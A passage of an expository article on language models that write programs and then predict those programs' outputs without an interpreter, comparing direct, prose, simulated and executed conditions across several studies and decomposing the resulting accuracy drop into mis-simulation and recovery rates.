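# Language models simulating the execution of their own generated programs

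## Writing a program, running it, and predicting its output

In program-aided reasoning, a large language model answers a question by writing a short program, which an ordinary computer runs, and the program's output is the answer. The method dates from late 2022, and on arithmetic it is usually more accurate than having the model reason in words. Researchers soon tried a variant in which the model writes the program and then predicts its output without running it. Accuracy usually falls, sometimes by more than half, and some researchers have interpreted this as a sign that language models cannot carry out the plans they write.

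### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the network picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers and yields one token, so an answer of forty tokens takes forty forward passes. Each pass can use all the text so far, including what the model has written.

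In the early experiments, researchers steered the models mostly by example. The prompt, the text given to the model, held a few solved problems followed by a new one, and the model continued in the same pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, called a prompt zero-shot if it held only an instruction, one-shot if it held a single example, and few-shot if it held more. Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, while the experiments on program-aided reasoning mostly used three to eight. The examples do not change the network, but they largely determine what kind of text it produces, so if the solved problems show only answers, the model tends to give only an answer.

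Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added worked steps to each example in the prompt. In an example about a man buying tennis balls, the response first stated that he started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11, whereas an ordinary prompt gave only "The answer is 11". A chain of thought is a series of these intermediate steps in ordinary language, ending in the answer. Adding them greatly raised the largest models' accuracy on school arithmetic.

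Nearly all the work described here uses programs written in Python. An interpreter is software that carries out a program's instructions one after another. The program state is the set of values that its variables hold at a given moment of the run. A line such as `x = x + 1` changes the state, and the next line starts from the new state.

### Formulation and calculation

In a chain of thought, a model often breaks a problem into the right steps but gets the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by having the model turn the question into a program that would give the right answer if executed correctly, then running the program in a Python interpreter. The solved examples in the prompts end with the program and omit the final answer, since the model no longer has to supply one. They also use descriptive variable names, such as `num_apples_in_basket`, to keep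 the code tied to the things in the question.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published nearly the same idea a little later in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They described it as separating computation from reasoning, and gave three reasons why language models shouldn't do the computation. Models make arithmetic mistakes, especially with large numbers. Models also cannot solve complicated expressions such as polynomial equations. Finally, they are very inefficient at repetition, because a calculation that a program expresses in a two-line loop may take a model fifty written steps.

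Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had already trained models to mark calculations in their written solutions with a special notation, and a calculator then filled in the results. But the calculator handles one operation at a time, so the model still has to carry each result to the right place in the next sentence, whereas a program passes values from line to line automatically. This difference seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues added a calculator to chains of thought, accuracy on school word problems rose by about two percentage points, compared with more than eight for programs.

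### One problem under four conditions

In a school-style math problem, a shop has 847 boxes of 36 pens each. It sells 5,219 pens and packs the rest in bags of 7. How many full bags does it get?

In the *direct condition* the model gives the answer at once:

> 3,610

The model never writes out the total number of pens or the number left after the sale, so it does any multiplying, subtracting and dividing within the few forward passes that produce the digits of its answer.

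In the *prose condition* the model writes a chain of thought, with no program and no interpreter:

> 847 boxes of 36 pens make 30,492 pens. After selling 5,219, the shop has 25,273 left. Dividing by 7 gives 3,610 bags, with 3 pens left over.

Here the model both plans and calculates, and an error in one step carries into later ones. If it wrote 30,482 for the first product and made no other mistake, it would arrive at 3,609 bags. Program-aided reasoning was meant to remove this kind of failure, where a correct plan leads to a wrong answer because of an arithmetic error.

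In the *executed condition* the model writes a program and stops:

```
pens = 847 * 36
left = pens - 5219
answer = left // 7
```

In Python, the double slash divides and drops the remainder. The interpreter computes 30,492, then 25,273, then 3,610, without arithmetic errors. But the model can still formulate the problem incorrectly. It might omit the subtraction, or write a single slash and get 3,610.43 bags, and the interpreter would run the faulty program exactly as written.

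In the *simulated condition* the model writes the same sort of program, nobody runs it, and the model has to state the output itself. It can do so in two ways. In *final-answer simulation* it writes only the output after the code:

```
pens = 847 * 36
left = pens - 5219
answer = left // 7
ans = 3610
```

Gao and colleagues tried this form. Their prompts resembled the ones they used with the interpreter, except that each example program had its answer attached. One example counts a boy's toys at Christmas in half a dozen lines of code, followed immediately by `ans = 9`.

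In *state-trace simulation* the model writes the program state after every line before it gives the output:

```
pens = 847 * 36       state: {pens = 30492}
left = pens - 5219    state: {pens = 30492, left = 25273}
answer = left // 7    state: {pens = 30492, left = 25273, answer = 3610}
```

The idea is older than program-aided reasoning. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted that models did badly at predicting the output of Python code, even code that solved tasks the same models could solve. They trained a model to write a trace instead, which lists each line of code as it runs, followed by the values of the local variables. A line inside a loop appears each time it runs, so a three-line program may have a trace thousands of lines long. Meta's *CWM* (2025) describes a model trained partly on similar data, which records the local variables before and after each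 executed line of Python.

In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested both forms of simulation on the same tasks. In their own method, Python runs every line it can and the model predicts the results of the rest. They designed it so that programs could include steps like `is_fruit(object)`, which is easy for a language model to judge but very hard for a programmer to define. For comparison, they also had the model predict the result of the whole program, and those runs are more useful here.

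In the pen problem, the executed condition and either form of simulation can use the same formulation, with the model doing the calculation in simulation instead of the interpreter. The prose condition differs from final-answer simulation in two ways, since it uses sentences instead of code and also writes out the numbers 30,492 and 25,273. If a model does worse in final-answer simulation than in prose, the cause may be the code or the missing numbers. State-trace simulation includes those numbers. Final-answer simulation is closer to the direct condition with a plan placed in front of it, in terms of what the model can write before answering.

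Even the first comparison needs care, because a model given a different prompt may write a different program. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, avoided this problem by running in Python the same programs whose output the model had just predicted. They also included a prose condition. Their simulation is looser than the two above. The model writes the program, reasons about it step by step in words, and then answers.

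Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, so asking for the output alone no longer guarantees that the model predicted it without intermediate steps. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of programs that other people wrote, therefore treats reasoning as a setting to switch on or off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8 percent with reasoning set high and 25.2 percent with it off, though "off" for that model meant the lowest available level. Scores for the same model without an interpreter can thus differ by about fifty points, depending on a setting that a short summary might not mention.

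### The tests

Three collections of problems recur in this work. GSM8K, released by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, contains about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. The pen problem has the same form but larger numbers than most. Gao and colleagues cite a count in which half the numbers in GSM8K were whole numbers from 0 to 8. They made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. They got most of the new reference answers by putting the new number into a program their own method had written and running it again. They checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no errors, but the answer key may still favor their method.

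BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 varied tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models. Some are nearly pure calculation, such as evaluating a long bracketed sum. Others call for judgment about language or taste, such as recommending a film. Many mix the two, as when a question lists furniture and groceries and asks how many of the items are vegetables. The mixture matters here because a program can express a sum more naturally than a taste in films. Guessing also inflates scores on the set a little. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) notes that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another 5 have at most five. Leading models already scored above 90 percent on the set when that paper was written.

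*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can predict the output of programs they did not write. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input, and asks models for the output. A second task gives the output and asks for an input that would produce it. Because the model does not write the function, a wrong answer cannot come from a badly planned program. Hard arithmetic is also an unlikely cause, because the benchmark's filter allowed only arithmetic on whole numbers, with at least one number in each operation being 3 or less.

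The model must still keep track of small changes in the right order, and in 2024 even the best models got this wrong on functions that look trivial. One such function removes any letters "a" from the end of a string and then any letters "e". The string "xxxxaaee" ends in "e", so the first step removes nothing and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 predicted "xxxx", the result of doing the two steps in the opposite order.

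The same test is close to trivial for a model with an interpreter, so it is informative only about models that cannot use one. *Codoku* (2026) reports a pilot in which GLM 5.2, working as a coding agent that could run programs, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes.

### What the fall might measure

The accuracy drop is accuracy in the executed condition minus accuracy in the simulated condition, in percentage points. Gao and colleagues first measured it on GSM8K with final-answer simulation, where accuracy fell from 72.0 percent when the programs were executed to 23.2 percent when the model simulated them. They concluded that models can be excellent at specifying plans but "are still incapable of executing them".

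That may be right, but the pen problem suggests that "incapable" could cover several different failures. Suppose a model writes the three lines correctly and then gives 3,580 as the output. Perhaps no prompt would get the right number out of that network. Perhaps the model would have got it if the prompt had let it write 30,492 first, or if its training had included a few million traces of running programs. Or the same model might have solved the problem in plain sentences, and putting the question into code caused the error. The wrong answer would look the same in the results in every case, so a fall in accuracy when the model replaces the interpreter in the last step doesn't by itself show which of these explanations is right.

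## The first experiments and their numbers

Program-aided reasoning changed chain-of-thought prompting by writing the solved examples in Python and having an interpreter do the calculating. Either change could have raised the scores, so Gao and colleagues tested a model that simulated running its own programs. If the gain came from the Python examples, the model should have done nearly as well without the interpreter.

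### Codex without an interpreter

The experiments used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex model for writing code. The model always produced the most probable next token, so the output involved no random sampling. The score is the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems for which the final number was correct.

The form of the prompt matters a great deal here because it set a pattern of going straight from the program to the final number. In the example about the boy's toys, he gets two from each parent, but the total, 4, appears nowhere between the question and the answer.

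Codex solved 23.2 percent of the problems (about 306) when it simulated the execution of its own programs, and 72.0 percent (about 950) when an interpreter ran them. It solved 65.6 percent when it reasoned in prose and 19.7 percent when it answered directly.

It isn't clear how much better simulation did than direct answering. Gao and colleagues put the gain at 4.5 points in their main text, but the scores in their table are 3.5 points apart. They also took the direct score from Wei and colleagues instead of running that condition themselves. On a test of this size, a gap of about three points would be weak evidence of a real difference. By either figure, having a program to work from helped Codex very little.

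Gao and colleagues concluded that the main benefit of their method came from working with the interpreter, not only from a better prompt, and their numbers support that. But another of the results conflicts with their broader claim that models cannot execute their own plans. The same model, also without an interpreter, solved nearly two thirds of the problems when its prompt let it work in sentences, even though it had to do all the arithmetic itself.

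Codex's arithmetic in prose was less reliable with larger numbers. On GSM-Hard, it scored 23.1 percent when it reasoned in prose and 61.2 percent when its programs were executed. However, the simulated score comes from GSM8K, where most of the numbers are small and Codex could usually handle them in prose.

### The same result from other prompts

Two other groups soon tried removing the outside solver from similar systems. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) wanted a model's answer to come from its written reasoning, which an ordinary chain of thought does not guarantee. In one example they reprint, the model's chain of thought arrives at 200 dollars for a problem about Lego sets, but its final answer is 0. In their method, the model splits a question into numbered subquestions, writes them as comments, and answers each in code. An outside program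 then computes the result.

In a test they called "no solver", Lyu and colleagues added a line with the answer to the end of every example in the prompt, and the model had to supply that line for new problems. This is final-answer simulation again, except that the code now comes with a commentary. They again used code-davinci-002, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3 percent with the solver to 21.5 percent without it. Changing the examples in the prompt cannot easily explain such a large fall, because accuracy stayed between 71.1 and 72.6 percent when they tried five other sets of examples with the solver in place.

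In *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model writes equations or logical conditions instead of a program that lists calculations in order, and an automated theorem prover called Z3 finds the values that satisfy them. Given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, for instance, the solver finds that x is 2 and y is 1, although the specification contains no steps for getting there. When the model had to answer straight after writing its own equations, it scored 23.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 71.7 percent when Z3 solved them. Solving the equations is in principle harder for the model than simulating a program, because it also has to decide what to calculate and in what order.

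Li and colleagues tested GSM8K too, using text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, and three solved examples. The four sets of results, in percent correct, are strikingly alike:

| GSM8K | Direct | Final-answer simulation | Prose | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 19.7 | 23.2 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 19.6 | 21.5 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Ye and colleagues (equations) | 22.2 | 23.7 | 62.7 | 71.7 |
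| Li and colleagues | 16 | 22 | 63 | 71 |

Across the four experiments, final-answer simulation scores at most six points above direct answering and about 40 points below prose. This agreement is weaker evidence about language models in general than it looks, because three of the experiments used the same model on the same problems. They are also hard to repeat because OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in March 2023, which Lyu and colleagues list among the limitations of their study.

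The agreement between the experiments makes it unlikely that a quirk in one group's prompt caused the fall. The models wrote bare Python in one experiment, Python with numbered subquestions in another, and equations in a third. In all three, the answer came right after the formal part, with no intermediate results.

Ye and colleagues also tested this common feature by having the model write its equations as before and then solve them step by step in sentences, still without the solver. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.7 to 63.2 percent, about the same as when the model worked in ordinary prose. So accuracy had been low because the model had to answer without working through the steps, and putting these problems into formal notation did no visible harm.

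On a harder subset of GSM8K, made up of problems whose human-written solutions use systems of equations, writing the equations first raised the model's accuracy. The model got 54.5 percent right when it solved its equations in sentences, compared with 46.5 percent in ordinary prose. It got 26.6 percent when it answered straight from the equations, compared with 21.0 percent in the direct condition. The solver reached 69.4 percent, about 15 points above the model's best result. In 40 problems that the solver got right and the model got wrong in sentences, Ye and colleagues found that 29 of the failures came from faulty reasoning and 11 from faulty calculation.

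### Dates, families and a kitchen robot

The size of the fall depended on the kind of question. Lyu and colleagues ran their no-solver test on three other kinds, all with code-davinci-002. The first asks for a date, given facts about other dates. The second, from a collection called CLUTRR, asks how two people in a short story are related. For example, if Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, then Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson. The third asks for a list of actions a kitchen robot should take, for example when someone has spilled a coke and wants something to clean up with.

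| Percent correct | Direct | No solver | Prose | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 51.3 | 57.9 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relations | 42.0 | 40.9 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Robot actions | 82.5 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 |

(The changes that they report in their text differ from these figures by up to two points, but go in the same direction.)

On family relations, the model did no better with its own formal version of the story than with no written steps. Ye and colleagues found almost the same thing on CLUTRR, where the model scored 40.7 percent answering from its specification and 41.2 percent answering directly. Their solver scored 68.3 percent.

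The robot task is the exception, because removing the solver did not lower accuracy. Lyu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The task may simply be easy, since the robot has only three kinds of action and every version of the prompt scored around 90 percent. The answer is also a sequence of actions, each matching a step in the model's written reasoning, whereas a date or a family relation comes only after all the steps. If the second reason is right, the robot task did not really test the model without intermediate steps, because the model had already written the earlier actions by the time it wrote the last one.

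### Writing down the variables

Li and colleagues' results for state-trace simulation are the most useful for separating the effect of the code from the effect of the missing intermediate numbers.

On GSM8K, writing out the variables doubled accuracy, from 22 to 45 percent. Executing the programs gave 71 percent, so the trace closed almost half the gap. Much of the accuracy drop in final-answer simulation therefore came from how the researchers asked for the answer, and that format alone is not enough to judge what the model can execute.

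But 45 percent is well below the 63 percent that the same model reached in prose, where it also wrote out its intermediate results. Part of the reason may be that a model's training text probably contains far more worked solutions in sentences than lists of variable values. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it did not vary the training.

The conditions ranked in the same order when Li and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt whose three examples came from other tasks, which showed the format but not how to solve a school word problem. The model scored 14 percent in the direct condition, 16 with final-answer simulation, 41 with state traces, 55 with prose and 60 with Python.

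### Results by task

Li and colleagues reported their BIG-Bench Hard results in more detail, with a score for each of the 23 tasks. Eleven of the tasks are algorithmic, meaning they mostly require following a procedure. On these, text-davinci-003 averaged 41 percent in the direct condition, 50 with final-answer simulation, 58 with state traces, 71 in prose and 80 with Python.

These averages make the accuracy drop look smaller than it was. If Python could not run a program, Li and colleagues counted the answer as wrong, and on two of the eleven tasks this happened every time. On the other nine, Python averages 98 percent, final-answer simulation 47 and state-trace simulation 53. The accuracy drop is then 51 points for final answers and 45 for state traces, instead of the 30 and 22 that the overall averages suggest. The nine tasks differ widely:

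| Percent correct | Direct | Final-answer simulation | State-trace simulation | Prose | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 100 |
| Closing brackets (Dyck languages) | 6 | 7 | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| Geometric shapes | 48 | 44 | 13 | 66 | 100 |
| Word sorting | 51 | 54 | 54 | 50 | 100 |
| Object counting | 30 | 50 | 57 | 82 | 98 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 25 | 24 | 71 | 72 | 96 |
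| Web of Lies | 54 | 50 | 96 | 100 | 97 |
| Boolean expressions | 88 | 90 | 95 | 89 | 100 |
| Temporal sequences | 38 | 99 | 93 | 60 | 93 |

In Web of Lies, each person in a chain says whether the one before tells the truth, and the model must work out whether the last one does. When the model had to state its program's output at once, it scored 50 percent, the same as guessing between the two possible answers. When it could write down each value along the way, it scored 96 percent, one point below the score when Python ran the program. In tracking shuffled objects, people keep swapping things and the model must work out who ends up with what. Writing down the values raised its score on this task from the level of guessing to 71 percent.

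The traces made no difference in multi-step arithmetic, where simulated execution still scored zero. A typical question asks for the value of ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)). Python can evaluate the whole expression in a single line, and a trace that records the variables after each line would then contain only the answer. That would explain why tracing failed while prose, which lets the model work through the expression piece by piece, reached 48 percent. Neither method used an interpreter, so a simulated score of zero is a poor measure of what a model can calculate.

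In Li and colleagues' table, tracing the state fails to improve the results in some tasks, although they write that it improves them in each one. On geometric shapes, where the model has to name a figure from a description of how to draw it, the score fell from 44 to 13 percent.

Tracing seems to help when the model writes a new program for each question. On six tasks where it had to do this and Python could run the program, tracing raised the average from 52 to 71 percent. Five of the nine tasks (arithmetic, brackets, shapes, sorting and Boolean expressions) use the same program for every question, and there final-answer simulation averaged 39 percent and state traces 33, compared with 38 for direct answering. A program written for one question tends to list that question's facts line by line, so a trace can follow them. A general program is more likely to put the work inside a loop or a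 built-in function, where a short trace may skip it.

The result for temporal sequences is unlike any other in the table. The task is to work out when someone could have gone somewhere, given what they were doing at other times. Final-answer simulation scored 99 percent, better than Python and 61 points better than direct answering, so the program helped a great deal here even though no interpreter ran it.

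On the twelve tasks that depend more on language, the model, rather than the interpreter, scored higher. Python averaged only 18 percent because most of the programs contained steps it could not run, while the model scored 63 percent with final answers and 68 percent with traces. Subtracting the model's score from Python's gives a negative accuracy drop, but this reflects Python's poor results on tasks involving jokes and film recommendations. Simulation had no clear advantage over direct answering, which scored 67 percent.

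### Later models

Li and colleagues also ran two chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on BIG-Bench Hard with instructions only and no solved examples. GPT-4 scored 70 percent when it answered directly, 75 when it simulated its code, 78 when it reasoned in prose and 82 with Python. GPT-3.5 scored 51, 45, 56 and 56 in the same order, so it did worse simulating its code than answering directly.

GPT-4's 7-point drop in accuracy is not comparable with the 51 points that text-davinci-003 lost on the nine algorithmic tasks, so the smaller figure does not establish rapid progress. GPT-4's score covers all 23 tasks, including those where a program is of little use, and GPT-4 was instructed to write code only if that would help. When Python was available, GPT-4 also received the interpreter's output or error message before giving its final answer, so it could make up for a program that had failed. All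 of this obscures the difference between running a program and simulating it. Simulation still scored lower than prose for both models.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar design to a wider range of models, using GSM8K, GSM-Hard and two collections of logic problems. The model first wrote a plan, either a Python program for the math problems or a set of logical formulas for the logic problems. It then either answered at once or worked through the plan step by step in words. In a further condition, an outside tool solved the plan.

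For many of the models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement over direct answering. Strong results required the model to write out its working, especially in math, and in most cases the tool did even better. The comparison with the tool is inexact because Sprague and colleagues took some of the prompts for the tool and for the model's own solving from different papers, so the plans may also have differed.

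They describe chain of thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. In their account, a model that writes out its steps does carry out its plan, but makes more mistakes than a tool would. This conclusion is milder than the one Gao and colleagues drew from final answers alone.

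## What the accuracy drop is made of

Two models can have the same accuracy drop for different reasons. One might write correct programs for 90 percent of the problems and mispredict 30 percent of those programs' outputs, while another writes correct programs for only 30 percent and mispredicts 90 percent of their outputs. Both lose 27 points when they predict the outputs themselves instead of using an interpreter, although the first is far better at simulating a program. Telling the two cases apart requires data that record, for each problem, whether the program was correct and whether the model's answer was.

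### Correct programs and wrong ones

Suppose the model writes one program for each question, and both the interpreter and the model supply an output for that same program. A program counts as correct here if running it gives the right answer to the question. Three shares then describe everything that can happen:

- *c* is the share of programs that are correct.
- *m*, the mis-simulation rate, is the share of correct programs whose output the model predicts wrongly.
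- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of wrong or failing programs for which the model still gives the right answer.

Executed accuracy is just *c*, since the interpreter adds no errors of its own. The simulating model can be right in two ways. It can correctly predict the output of a correct program, which happens on a share *c* × (1 − *m*) of the questions. Or it can reach the right answer despite a wrong program, on a share (1 − *c*) × *r*. Subtracting both from *c* gives the accuracy drop:

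```
executed accuracy  = c
simulated accuracy = c × (1 − m) + (1 − c) × r
accuracy drop      = c × m − (1 − c) × r
```

Tong and colleagues derive the same result in terms of error rates. The result is an identity, so it holds for any model and any set of questions, as long as both conditions use the same programs.

Recovery makes the drop smaller, but it isn't good simulation. Suppose the model's program for the pen problem leaves out the subtraction and divides all 30,492 pens into bags of 7, giving an output of 4,356. A model that simulates this program perfectly will also answer 4,356, which is wrong. If the model answers 3,610 instead, it gets the question right by not following its program. A perfect simulator would therefore have a drop of about zero and, apart from programs that fail to run, a recovery rate of zero.

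The drop also depends on how often the model writes correct programs. With a mis-simulation rate of 50 percent and no recovery, a model loses 20 points if 40 percent of its programs are correct and 45 points if 90 percent are. A model's accuracy drop can therefore more than double because it writes more correct programs, even if it predicts outputs equally well.

### Forty algorithmic tasks

Applying the identity requires an experiment that runs the same programs the model simulated. Tong and colleagues did this on 40 tasks whose answers a computer can check. The tasks come from CLRS-30, a collection of textbook algorithms; NP-Hard-Eval, a collection of hard optimization and search problems; and the researchers' own suite. They include arithmetic with numbers of varying length, searching and sorting, comparing strings, finding shortest paths in a network, and planning the shortest round trip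 through a set of cities.

Six models attempted each of 1,113 problems three times, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 20,034 attempts in each condition. In the prose condition, the prompt told the models to write a rationale and an answer without using code. In the simulated condition, the model wrote a program, reasoned about it and gave an answer, all in one reply. The researchers ran the program from that reply with five scientific libraries available.

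The models scored 17.21 percent when they reasoned in prose, 17.37 percent when they simulated their programs and 48.84 percent when Python ran them. Accuracy dropped 31.47 points from execution to simulation (95 percent confidence interval 29.20 to 33.71). Simulation scored 0.15 points higher than prose (interval −0.30 to +0.61), so neither was clearly better overall. Tong and colleagues conclude that the advantage of tool use comes from reliable execution, and that writing the reasoning as code contributes little by itself.

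They also report how often only one of the two outputs was right. The program gave the right answer and the model a wrong one in 33.08 percent of attempts, and the reverse happened in 1.61 percent. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Percent of all attempts | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program correct | 15.76 | 33.08 | 48.84 |
| Program wrong or failing | 1.61 | 49.55 | 51.16 |
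| Total | 17.37 | 82.63 | 100 |

The mis-simulation rate, the share of correct programs for which these models gave the wrong output, is 33.08 divided by 48.84, or about 68 percent. The recovery rate is 1.61 divided by 51.16, or about 3 percent. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from correct programs whose output the models got wrong, and recovery offsets very little of it.

Even the 3 percent probably overstates how often a model noticed a mistake in its program and worked around it. About 70 percent of the failing programs ran and gave a wrong answer. The others contained a syntax error, crashed or ran out of time. If a program was only too slow, a model could simulate it faithfully and reach the right answer, which would still count as recovery. Tong and colleagues point out that a model may also ignore the program and work out the answer from the question, so they treat their figure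 as an upper limit.

### What the totals alone allow

The earlier experiments report only the two accuracies, not the share of questions answered correctly both ways, but the accuracies still give a lower bound on the mis-simulation rate. If executed accuracy is *E* and simulated accuracy is *S*, the model wrote a correct program and correctly predicted its output on at most a fraction *S* of the questions. So on at least *E* − *S* of the questions it wrote a correct program but predicted the wrong output, and the mis-simulation rate is at least (*E* − *S*) / *E*.

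Gao and colleagues report scores on GSM8K of 72.0 percent when Python runs the programs and 23.2 percent when the model simulates them. In simulation, the model therefore missed at least about 68 percent (48.8 / 72.0) of the problems it solved with Python. Li and colleagues' model scored 71 percent with Python and 22 percent when it simulated only the final answer, which puts the minimum at about 69 percent. With state traces it scored 45 percent, which lowers the minimum to about 37 percent.

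These are minimums, and the true rates could be much higher. In both cases of final-answer simulation, the totals allow a mis-simulation rate of 100 percent, which would mean that every right answer came with a wrong program. That is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires knowing how many right answers came with correct programs. For state traces the maximum is 77 percent, because at least 16 of the 45 points must have come with correct programs. The minimum is probably close to the true rate when models rarely reach a right answer after writing a wrong program. In Tong and colleagues' data, for example, the totals give a minimum of 64 percent, and the actual figure is 68.

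The calculation also assumes that the model wrote equally good programs in both conditions. Gao and colleagues used a slightly different prompt for simulation, which could have changed the programs. If the programs from the simulated condition would have scored only 60 percent in an interpreter, then 12 of the 48.8 points would be due to worse formulation, and the minimum mis-simulation rate would be 61 percent. Running those programs in an interpreter would show their actual score and would take little compute.

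### Where the three-way comparison is weak

The study by Tong and colleagues avoids this problem, but its averages obscure differences between tasks. Its 40 tasks are sorted into eight groups by how quickly the work grows with input size. In three of the groups, the models scored 0.0 percent in every condition, including when Python ran their programs. These three groups contain 10 of the tasks and 106 of the 1,113 problems, and all 1,908 attempts at them failed in each condition.

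These tasks include sorting, scheduling and finding the outer boundary of a set of points. It is more likely that the answer key expected something other than what the question led the models to produce, such as a different format, than that the programs were all wrong. The same models wrote correct programs for much harder optimization problems about 70 percent of the time. In four more tasks, with 135 problems, executed programs scored only 7.5 percent.

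Excluding the 106 problems with failed groups would raise the drop from 31 points to about 35. The mis-simulation rate would stay at 68 percent, because it counts only correct programs. The failed groups also weaken the finding that prose and simulation are equally good, because almost a tenth of the problems could not have shown a difference between the two.

More than half of the drop comes from six tasks, which contain about a third of the problems. Tong and colleagues label these tasks NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Executed programs scored 69.7 percent on them, compared with 16.8 percent for simulation and 17.6 percent for prose. The programs could use PuLP, an optimization library, and might need only a few lines to state the problem before calling the library to solve it. A model simulating such a program would have few steps to follow and would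 have to find the best solution some other way, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it can follow its own code.

The three arithmetic tasks are a fairer test in this respect. Executed accuracy was 86.2 percent and simulated accuracy was 47.3 percent, so the models gave the wrong output when simulating at least 45 percent of their correct programs. That is still high, but well below the 76 percent minimum for the NP-hard group.

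The choice of models matters too. The last column of this table applies the lower bound to each of the six:

| Percent correct | Prose | Simulated | Executed | Mis-simulation rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 | 65 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 69 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 | 70 |
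| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 | 74 |

The result goes in the same direction for every model, so no single weak model is responsible for it. The size of the drop is a poor way to rank models, however. Mixtral and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost equal drops, at 28.9 and 29.7 points, but Mixtral's minimum mis-simulation rate is ten points higher because fewer of its programs were correct.

Each model scores about the same in prose and in simulation. GPT-4o mini did 1.2 points better in prose, and Codestral, Mistral's model for writing code, did 0.8 points better in simulation. Only GPT-4o mini's difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing six models. Both differences are far smaller than the accuracy drop of 23 points or more.

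All six are small, fast or older models, and Tong and colleagues list the thin coverage of stronger ones among their limitations. They also ran two leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 350 of the problems, and two models specialized in code, Grok Code Fast 1 and Qwen3 Coder, on subsets of about the same size. The leading models' scores look quite different from those of the six. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 percent in prose, 41.4 in simulation and 54.0 with Python, so its drop was less than 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7, 73.4 and 77.5. If those figures are right, Opus did much better simulating a program than working in prose, and the interpreter added only about four points.

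Those figures, however, count only the replies from which the researchers could extract an answer, and the number of these varies widely. For Opus, they had 330 usable answers in prose, 158 in simulation and only 138 from executed programs. The problems with usable answers may have been the easier ones. Counting every unusable answer as wrong, with 350 problems in each condition, changes the picture:

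| Percent correct | Prose | Simulated | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, usable answers only | 42.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4, all problems | 42.6 | 41.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usable answers only | 52.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all problems | 49.7 | 33.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok Code Fast 1, usable answers only | 47.7 | 47.7 | 56.0 |
| Grok Code Fast 1, all problems | 47.7 | 47.7 | 45.4 |
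| Qwen3 Coder, usable answers only | 30.2 | 26.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder, all problems | 29.7 | 26.9 | 48.0 |

Changing how wrongly formatted answers are counted moves prose from worst to best for Opus, and changes its accuracy drop from four points to slightly less than zero. Grok's drop also changes sign. Neither way of counting is clearly right, because an answer in the wrong format is not the same as a wrong calculation. The Opus results therefore don't show whether strong models are better at simulating code or at reasoning in prose.

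Tong and colleagues write that their results generally hold for the stronger models. They do hold for Qwen3 Coder, and more weakly for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had 175 correct programs and 145 correct simulated answers, so it made a wrong prediction for at least 30 of the correct programs, or 17 percent. For the six models in the main experiment, that minimum was between 50 and 74 percent. But GPT-5.4's programs were hardly better than theirs, with 50 to 54 percent correct when executed, against 42 to 53 percent for the six models. If the smaller set of problems is about as hard as the full one, GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped less nearly entirely because it simulated its programs better.

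### A large drop and a small gain

The accuracy drop is easy to mistake for what the interpreter is worth. On GSM8K, Codex lost 48.8 points when it had to simulate its programs. Yet giving it an interpreter raised its accuracy by only 6.4 points over prose, which needs no interpreter either. Both figures are correct, and the simulated condition connects them. The gain over prose is the sum of two steps, first from prose to simulation and then from simulation to execution:

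```
executed − prose = (simulated − prose) + (executed − simulated)
```

The second step is the accuracy drop. The first is the effect of making the model write a program and predict its output, when it could have reasoned in sentences. In percentage points:

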